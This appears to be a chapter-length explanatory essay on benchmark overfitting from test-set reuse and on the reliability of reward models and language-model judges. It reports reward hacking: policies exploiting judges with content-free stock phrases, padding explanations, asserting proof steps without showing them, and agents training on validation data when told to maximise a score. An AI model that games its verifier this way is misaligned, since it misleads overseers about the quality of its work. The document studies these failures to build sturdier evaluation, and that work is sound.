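The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples reserved for testing the result. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. Before the final test, their simulated analyst used the holdout set only for a seemingly sensible check, keeping the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. It then picked the 500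 with the strongest correlation in training and let them vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, though no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

### How quickly the error grows

Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the two general rates. If researchers fix all k models before seeing any scores, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / n). If each model may depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). The table applies both rates to 10,000 yes/no questions. The middle column gives a margin that covers all k attempts at once with 95% probability.

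| Attempts | Largest error if all attempts are fixed in advance | Score of the coin-tossers' vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 79% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 99% |

Increasing the number of fixed attempts from 1,000 to 100,000 adds half a point of error. Combining 100,000 guessers by vote reproduces almost the entire answer key. To prevent this by adding questions, an organiser has to enlarge the test in proportion to the number of attempts.

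### Two ways to reveal less

Another option is to make each score reveal less. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't locate it exactly.
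3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and takes one away from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the coin-tossers also answered 10,000 training questions. Almost all of them score close to 50% on both sets, so the analyst sees only their training scores. A vote based on those scores gets 60% on the training set and 50% on the holdout set. Because the two scores differ, the program returns about 50%.

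Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of classifiers an analyst may check can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit must grow slightly more slowly than the square of its size. The proof relies on differential privacy, which means that replacing a single example barely changes the probability of any answer, so an analyst who sees only the answers can't learn much about any particular example.

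The theorem is more useful as evidence that reuse can be safe than as a guide to how many examples to collect. For 1,000 classifiers, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, its formula requires about 70 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment with random attributes, which still prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. When they gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

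Blum and Hardt's remedy for competitions is the Ladder. A participant submits answers to the whole test, and the leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the participant doesn't learn whether the attempt was slightly better or much worse. Of 1,000 submissions of random guesses, only about seven would set a new record even without a margin, so the attacker has very few useful submissions to combine by vote.

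For any strategy and any number of submissions k, the error of the reported best score on a test set of n examples is at most on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n. The score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, so a participant can see only a limited number of different histories, and the rule for attempts fixed in advance covers all of them together. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

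With 10,000 questions and the best choice of margin, their formula limits the error to at most about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. That is weak protection in a short contest, where the coin-tossers' vote gains only 10 points anyway, but after a million submissions to an ordinary leaderboard, the vote would have recovered the whole answer key. In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce in the best of an equal number of random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

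*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most benchmarks have used neither remedy, so the theory suggests their scores should be badly inflated by now. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. The team collected and labeled new images by repeating the original procedure, with the same websites and labeler instructions, and ran old and new models on them.

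Every model scored lower. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand. On ImageNet the loss amounts to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was approximately

1.69 × (original accuracy) − 72.7.

A model that scored 90% on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would get about 88%. A 5-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of more than 8 points on the new one.

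Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the fall in accuracy. Chance would account for only a point or two. Overfitting to the old test should have hurt recent models most, because their designers had seen the most scores, but recent models lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell by 12.5. The remaining cause is a difference between the old and new images. When the team built a test from only the easiest of its new ImageNet images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small amount of overfitting shared equally by all the models remains possible, but the results rule out the idea that a decade of progress was mostly fitting to the test.

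Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because they need no new data. The organisers divide the test questions, usually at random, into a public part, which gives participants scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Participants don't know which questions are in which part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or a split that wasn't random, such as a contest about brain recordings that split the test data by person.

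Individual entrants do sometimes overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. *MS MARCO* (2021) found that the top public entry on a leaderboard for ranking search results would be expected to rank third or fourth on private questions. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because there were only 45 private questions.

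### Why practice looks better than theory

The coin-tossers' vote works because their errors are independent, but real models make many of the same errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. Kohli found that shared errors weaken a panel of judges, but they make a test set safer to reuse. If one of two similar models gets a fair score, the other probably does too, so testing both adds little risk of a misleading score.

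For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary formula allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the measured accuracy of one of them is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between the models' predictions allows about four times as many. Mania and colleagues also prove a better bound for adaptive attempts, but it depends on the similarity among all the models the analyst might have submitted, which is hard to measure.

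Reusing a test set also causes less overfitting when the questions have many classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) analyses an attacker who knows nothing about the labels. If the 10,000 questions had ten possible answers instead of two, random guessers would score 10%, and a vote of 1,000 guessers that counted the worse ones' votes negatively would score a little under 15%, about half the gain on yes/no questions. This protection weakens when the attacker has a good classifier that already rules out most of the classes.

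A third explanation is that researchers behave like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that people learn very little about a test's answers if they use it only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best.

Two studies from 2026 repeat the reassuring result under controlled conditions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each training step. Each run trained a model with 30 random settings, then picked the best one by its score on a separate validation set and, for comparison, by its score on the test set. Across 36,000 trained models, picking by the test set raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. On MRPC, a small benchmark for recognising paraphrases, the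 gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same settings. Both methods ranked the models in the same order on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of the other two only one pair of neighbours changed places.

That comparison assumes that everyone tunes on the test set. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% when tuned properly, and the runner-up scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, so the runner-up would have ranked first if only its developers had tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their settings at random rather than in response to earlier scores, and that they measured a single search rather than years of reuse by many groups.

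Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied a searcher that does respond to scores. Agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred attempts, and saw only each attempt's validation score. Their scores on a hidden holdout set followed the validation scores closely. The agents did as well or better with a one-bit version of the Ladder, in which they learned only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best.

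Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods generalise because they are easy to describe. They had a model summarise each improvement in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can describe a few familiar choices but can't list the test answers.

They then gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Of the 102 improvements, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given a summary of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38, but reproduced 58 of the other 64. Checking whether a fresh agent can reproduce a result from a short summary is therefore a promising test for overfitting, although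 the original agents were cheating openly. The experiment also suggests that seeing only the scores does much less harm than seeing the questions and answers.

### Why language models may be different

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the original CIFAR-10 replication, asked whether its result would hold for language modelling. That generalization is doubtful under current language-model evaluation, because some developers get more attempts than others and the test questions may have been in the models' training data.

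On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, visitors write a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few preferred companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

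Luck alone would not produce a gain of 100 points. If ten identical models each received 3,000 votes against equal opponents, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best would be about 10 points too high. That could be enough to change the order of close competitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the practice on the real site and found that submitting several versions helps even when the models are identical or nearly so. A larger gain, such as 100 points, requires versions that voters really do like to different degrees. The model the company then publishes is better at pleasing these voters but may not be better at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may fit the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

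The runner-up on MRPC took first place when access was unequal. Kaggle limits how often each team may submit and picks the winner using questions on which no team has received a score. A ranking based on the same votes that companies used to choose their versions has no such check.

Contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, resembles the case of the agents that had the validation data. Suppose one model can solve 62% of a benchmark's questions, and another can solve 60% but has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions. The second model scores 10% + 0.9 × 60%, or 64%, and takes the lead. Limits on submissions don't help because it needs only one, and the Ladder would report the score as a clear improvement. If every model had memorised the same questions, the ranking might survive, as it did when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every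 model on the test set. But developers use different data, and memorisation can differ widely between models, as it did between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500.

Contamination could also affect the 2026 agents, since a language model that had memorised validation data would have information that neither scores nor summaries control. Bertran and colleagues doubt this because their agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and because very short summaries worked badly. They concede that datasets collected after the model's training would be a better test.

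### What would settle it

Recht and colleagues describe an ideal experiment they could not run, which would collect one large set of questions, split it at random, and hide one part for several years. A version for language models would need three parts. The organisers would publish the first with its answers, keep the second on a server that returns only scores, and reveal nothing about the third until the end. Because the split is random, a wrong answer key or a run of hard questions would affect all three parts about equally. A model that scored higher on the second part than on the third would have gained from tuning, and one that scored higher on the first than on the second would have gained from leaked questions. The reassuring results would carry over to language models if both gaps stayed small for models trained years after publication and the three parts ranked the models in the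 same order.

The parts would have to be large. For a model that is right 75% of the time, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 1.2 points between its scores on two parts of 10,000 questions each, and up to about 5.4 points with 500 questions each. Many language model benchmarks are closer to the smaller size.

A site that ranks models by votes could publish how many private versions each company tested and collect new votes on the chosen version after its release. The drop in score would measure how much of the lead was luck. It wouldn't show whether the model had merely learned the voters' tastes, because the new votes would come from the same kind of voter.

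## Reward models and language models as judges

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes between two replies. Developers also use such votes to train a verifier, which then scores replies that nobody has read. They rely on such verifiers where no program can check the answer, for example when a model summarises a document, gives medical advice or writes a proof in ordinary prose.

### Two ways to grade without a program

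To train a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number. If two replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Training adjusts the weights so that the recorded choices become more probable. A 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead to 95%.

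A reward model trained on human preferences uses the difference between two replies' scores to predict which one people will prefer, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A score therefore shows how a reply compares with others, not whether it is correct, and anyone who wants a yes/no verdict has to choose a threshold. The preference data are also noisy, since human raters agree on only about 60% to 75% of pairs.

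A language-model judge needs no training of its own. Someone gives an existing model a question and an answer and asks for a verdict or a score. If the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge only has to compare the two answers. If it includes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, the judge checks the criteria one by one. With neither, the judge has to know the subject well enough to spot mistakes itself, which it may fail to do even in a narrow field. Ding and colleagues cite a report by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it evaluated its own work.

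### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized heavily against a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, which they treated as true quality.

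They used two optimizers, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so that d is 0 before any optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and
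- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The table shows the best-of-n curve for two invented reward models, both with a = 1. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Replies drawn (n) | d | True quality if b = 0.3 | True quality if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
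| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks at about 43 replies, and most of the gain is gone by 60,000. Lowering b by a third raises the peak by half and moves it to about 1,400 replies. The weaker model's score keeps rising even as quality falls, so an engineer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

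The reinforcement-learning curve has a similar shape. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting level when d is 7.4. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the same quality and to overshoot, so divergence is a poor way to compare the pressure different optimizers apply.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and each tenfold increase in size changed the coefficients by a roughly constant amount, though in reinforcement learning the coefficient a hardly depended on size. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had checked it only against the data used to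 choose it.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If so, training a new reward model on fresh replies should help. By the formula, splitting a run into k equal stages, each with its own new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final quality. This assumes the coefficients stay the same at every stage, which the team did not test.

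Surprisingly, a penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with a similar gap between apparent and true quality. So in this experiment a stronger optimizer did not exploit the verifier more. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

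### What later work added

The gold model's labels were always consistent, but human raters often disagree, so later experiments with the same set-up reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate that disagreement. Scoring conservatively with several reward models reduced overoptimization with and without the reversals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

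Later studies found that reward models that grade individual reasoning steps are also vulnerable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers without changing their content. In another, the score of a small model rewarded by such a verifier fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school math problems.

Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size has held up less well. As noted earlier, one judge without reference answers caught far fewer wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Both findings could be true, since Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and measured the effect of training. But their result is weak evidence that today's much stronger models exploit reward models no more than GPT-3-era ones did.

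### How often judges are wrong

Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The judge's acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.5 (0.838/0.336).

Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer at all. In one experiment, such responses won approval at average rates that depended strongly on the judge:

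| Judge | Content-free responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% |

The worst single case was 95.1%, and larger judges were not reliably safer. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the weakness extends beyond a single phrase. When other researchers searched for triggers against each judge separately, they raised the false acceptance rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With text that a model might plausibly write, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

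### Training against a judge

If a judge accepts a response with no content, training can easily spread that response, because it works on every question and takes no effort to produce. In one training run against such a judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the same stock phrase.

In another study, researchers trained the same model ten times on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps, and most of the outputs the judge wrongly accepted were empty. The other five runs showed no sign of the problem. If each run has an even chance of collapsing, a team that trains three times has a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse, so a few good runs don't show that a judge is safe.

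Retraining the judge on known triggers prevented collapse on both datasets tested in that study, but a new search soon found other triggers, as an earlier section described.

Even without such exploits, an inaccurate judge can make a model worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the trained model below its starting point, while those with 92% or more improved it. Plesner and colleagues found a similar effect in the programming experiments described earlier, where the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

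### Exceptions

Some learned verifiers are strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J, one minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.59, not much better than the 0.50 of the judge on MATH-500. By the theory of random errors, the two should be similarly useful for training. But an acceptance from AceMath multiplies the odds of correctness by about 30, compared with 2.5 for the MATH-500 judge. If 1% of answers are correct, 23% of the answers AceMath accepts are correct, compared with 2.5% for the other judge. The comparison somewhat favors AceMath because researchers made the wrong answers in its test by corrupting right ones, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

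A judge can also be strict mainly on hard questions. One judge rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

The form of a verifier's output also matters. A generative verifier writes an assessment before its verdict, while a discriminative one produces a score directly. Simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases but did not fool the discriminative ones. When researchers trained models against both kinds, the generative verifier's reward diverged from actual correctness after about 450 steps, while the discriminative verifier's did not. Scoring directly does not always prevent exploitation, though. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments also scored directly, as do many graders of individual reasoning steps, and optimizers exploited both. They exploited one of those step graders even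 though it had resisted a deliberate attack that used its internal calculations.

Judges that reason at length before grading seem more promising. In one study, models exploited non-reasoning judges of every size but did not exploit reasoning judges. However, as an earlier section described, the writing of the model trained with a reasoning judge fooled the separate judge used as the standard.

A judge can also help by reviewing only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. An audit of 226,000 such answers found that 38.5% were correct. TinyV, a method that uses a small judge this way, raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Correct answers that the rules accept stay accepted, but the judge can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and the study doesn't report how many it accepted.

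### Rubrics

Rubrics break a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into narrower ones, such as whether the reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A judge may still answer the narrower questions wrongly. Measured against a panel of frontier models, one weak judge had a false acceptance rate of 10.3% and a false rejection rate of 6.8% on medical criteria, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on science criteria. When 18 judges were tested on the harder half of a set of criteria that graders had disagreed about, their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

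The weak medical judge became less reliable as the model trained against it. As the model's score rose, the judge credited the model with meeting criteria it had previously missed. At first 39% of these new credits were wrong, and later 65% were. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when judges without the rubric compared replies from before and after training against the strong judge, they preferred the earlier replies on 78.4% of prompts. The model had improved on the rubric's criteria, but its replies had become worse in ways the rubric did not cover. A more accurate judge can't solve this, because it would still apply the same rubric.

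A model's performance depends heavily on the quality of the rubric used to train it. Models trained on rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for models whose rubrics were written without them. In another study, incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while reversed criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9.

Models also find some of a judge's biases faster than others. Researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, and models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. An auditing agent that did not know about the judge detected all six runs in which a bias was exploited.

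### Leniency towards reasons

Most of these experiments treat the verdict of another judge, or a panel of judges, as the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* instead uses the written policies described earlier, where a program can check both a decision and the reasons for it. Each policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the language model must name the features that determined the decision.

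The true reward combines the share of the named features that matter with the share of the needed features that the model names. If exactly three features determine a decision, an explanation that names only those three scores 1. An explanation that names those three and five others scores 1 on the second share but only 3/8 on the first, and about 0.55 overall.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and several degraded versions of it. Its true score on unseen policies started at 0.731.

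| What the verifier rewarded | Score by that verifier after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Named features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Needed features named, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two verifiers in the middle rows are optimistic, meaning they score explanations above their true value. Both give full marks to an explanation that names everything, and the model learned to pad its lists, as the researchers had predicted before training. The verifier that checked only the decision did less harm, but the model learned almost nothing from it because it already got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 steps, every answer in the group scored the same, which left no difference to learn from.

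A verifier with a language-model judge did no harm, but the judge had the easy job of identifying which features an explanation named, and the program did the rest of the scoring. The experiment is good evidence for giving judges narrow tasks, but not for letting them decide the whole verdict.

Before training, the researchers estimated how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The first optimistic verifier did so 20.8% of the time, between the rates for two verifiers that misread each feature at random, one 15% of the time and the other 30%. Random misreading only weakened the learning signal, whereas optimism left the model worse than before training. In all ten replication runs, training with the first optimistic verifier gave a lower true score than training with an exact one, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. The size of the gap varied too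 much between set-ups to predict.

### Strict enough for proofs

Written proofs are hard to judge because one false step can invalidate pages of correct work. The prompt alone makes a large difference to how well a language model judges them. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one model, Qwen3-30B, graded the same set of proofs with different prompts. With a general prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, but only 33% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, it accepted only 56% of the correct proofs, but 76% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Adding a rubric to a third prompt raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 39% to 61%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell by only six percentage points. A version of the model trained for grading reached 76%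 on both measures.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained a model against a single language-model judge with a rubric, and then had to replace the judge. Over several hundred training steps, scores rose, the proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and most of them adopted the same headings. At the hard points, the model wrote that a step could be shown but did not show it. According to MiniMax's *MaxProof* blog post, the share of proofs that the training judge scored highly and an independent judge scored very low grew from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

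That share understates the problem among the best-scoring proofs. Chen and colleagues took 30 proofs that had received a perfect score and had an independent judge, apparently another language model, grade them again. It rated 17% as correct, 50% as partly correct and 33% as wrong. One of the wrong proofs was for a problem about a tile whose shape appeared only in a missing figure. The model that wrote it chose a 2 × 2 square because that led to a neat answer.

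The independent judge also makes mistakes. One involves a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad about six boxes with one coin each. One kind of move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box, and another takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether such moves can leave five boxes empty and exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last. The model answered yes, mainly because it had found no obstacle, which is not a proof. The judge rejected this and said the answer was no, claiming that a certain weighted sum of the coins never changes its remainder when divided by 2011. The official answer is yes, and the judge's claim is false because the first box has weight 1 and the second weight 2, so taking a coin from the first and adding two to the second changes the sum by 3. Chen and colleagues repeat the judge's wrong answer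 in their discussion. The proof deserved its low score, but the judge's reason for it was invented, and any errors this judge makes also affect figures such as the 17%.

The replacement verifier has four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. Another model rewrites the remaining proofs in a uniform style, without standard openings and headings.
3. Three judges, built on two different models, score each proof. Two use a rubric, and the third looks for errors without one.
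4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

MiniMax takes the lowest score to reduce false acceptances, which training could make common, at the expense of more false rejections. If three judges each had the error rates measured on MATH-500 and made independent mistakes, all three would accept 59% of the right answers and 3.8% of the wrong ones. Acceptance by all three would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 15, compared with 2.5 for one judge. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

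The trained model, M3, also learned to criticise and repair proofs. For each contest problem, it writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times and keeps the lowest score. It then revises the best for up to ten rounds, stopping early once two proofs have perfect scores. Finally, M3 judges a tournament to choose which proof to submit. This procedure raised its score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

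Chen and colleagues report that an expert review confirmed all nine submitted proofs that had received full marks. This is encouraging, but nine proofs are few, and the verifier prompt printed in the paper includes a reference solution, which a model working on an open problem would not have. On one problem, the tournament also chose a proof worth 2 points when the pool contained another worth 6. Strict grading also led M3 to rely on long lists of cases on easier problems instead of finding the idea behind the problem.

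### What a surprising pass is worth

An exact verifier is as reliable on strange outputs as on ordinary ones, but a learned verifier is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data, and surprising results are unusual by definition. So the error rates that engineers measure on ordinary outputs understate how often a learned verifier is wrong about the results that would matter most. For example, one judge caught only 17% of a stronger model's wrong answers and rejected 49% of the right answers to its hardest problems. If both rates applied to the same hard problem, the judge would accept 83% of the wrong answers and 51% of the right ones, so its acceptance would make an answer less likely to be correct.

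A surprising result supported only by a reward model or a language-model judge should therefore be presumed an error or an exploit, particularly when the optimizer trained against that judge. A strict panel with a reference solution justifies more confidence, but reference solutions exist only for problems that somebody has already solved.

Judges are still useful for deciding what to check next. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, ten of them correct, and a judge with the error rates from MATH-500 grades them all. It passes about eight of the correct proofs and 333 of the wrong ones. A mathematician then has 341 proofs to read instead of 1,000, and each has a 2.5% chance of being correct.
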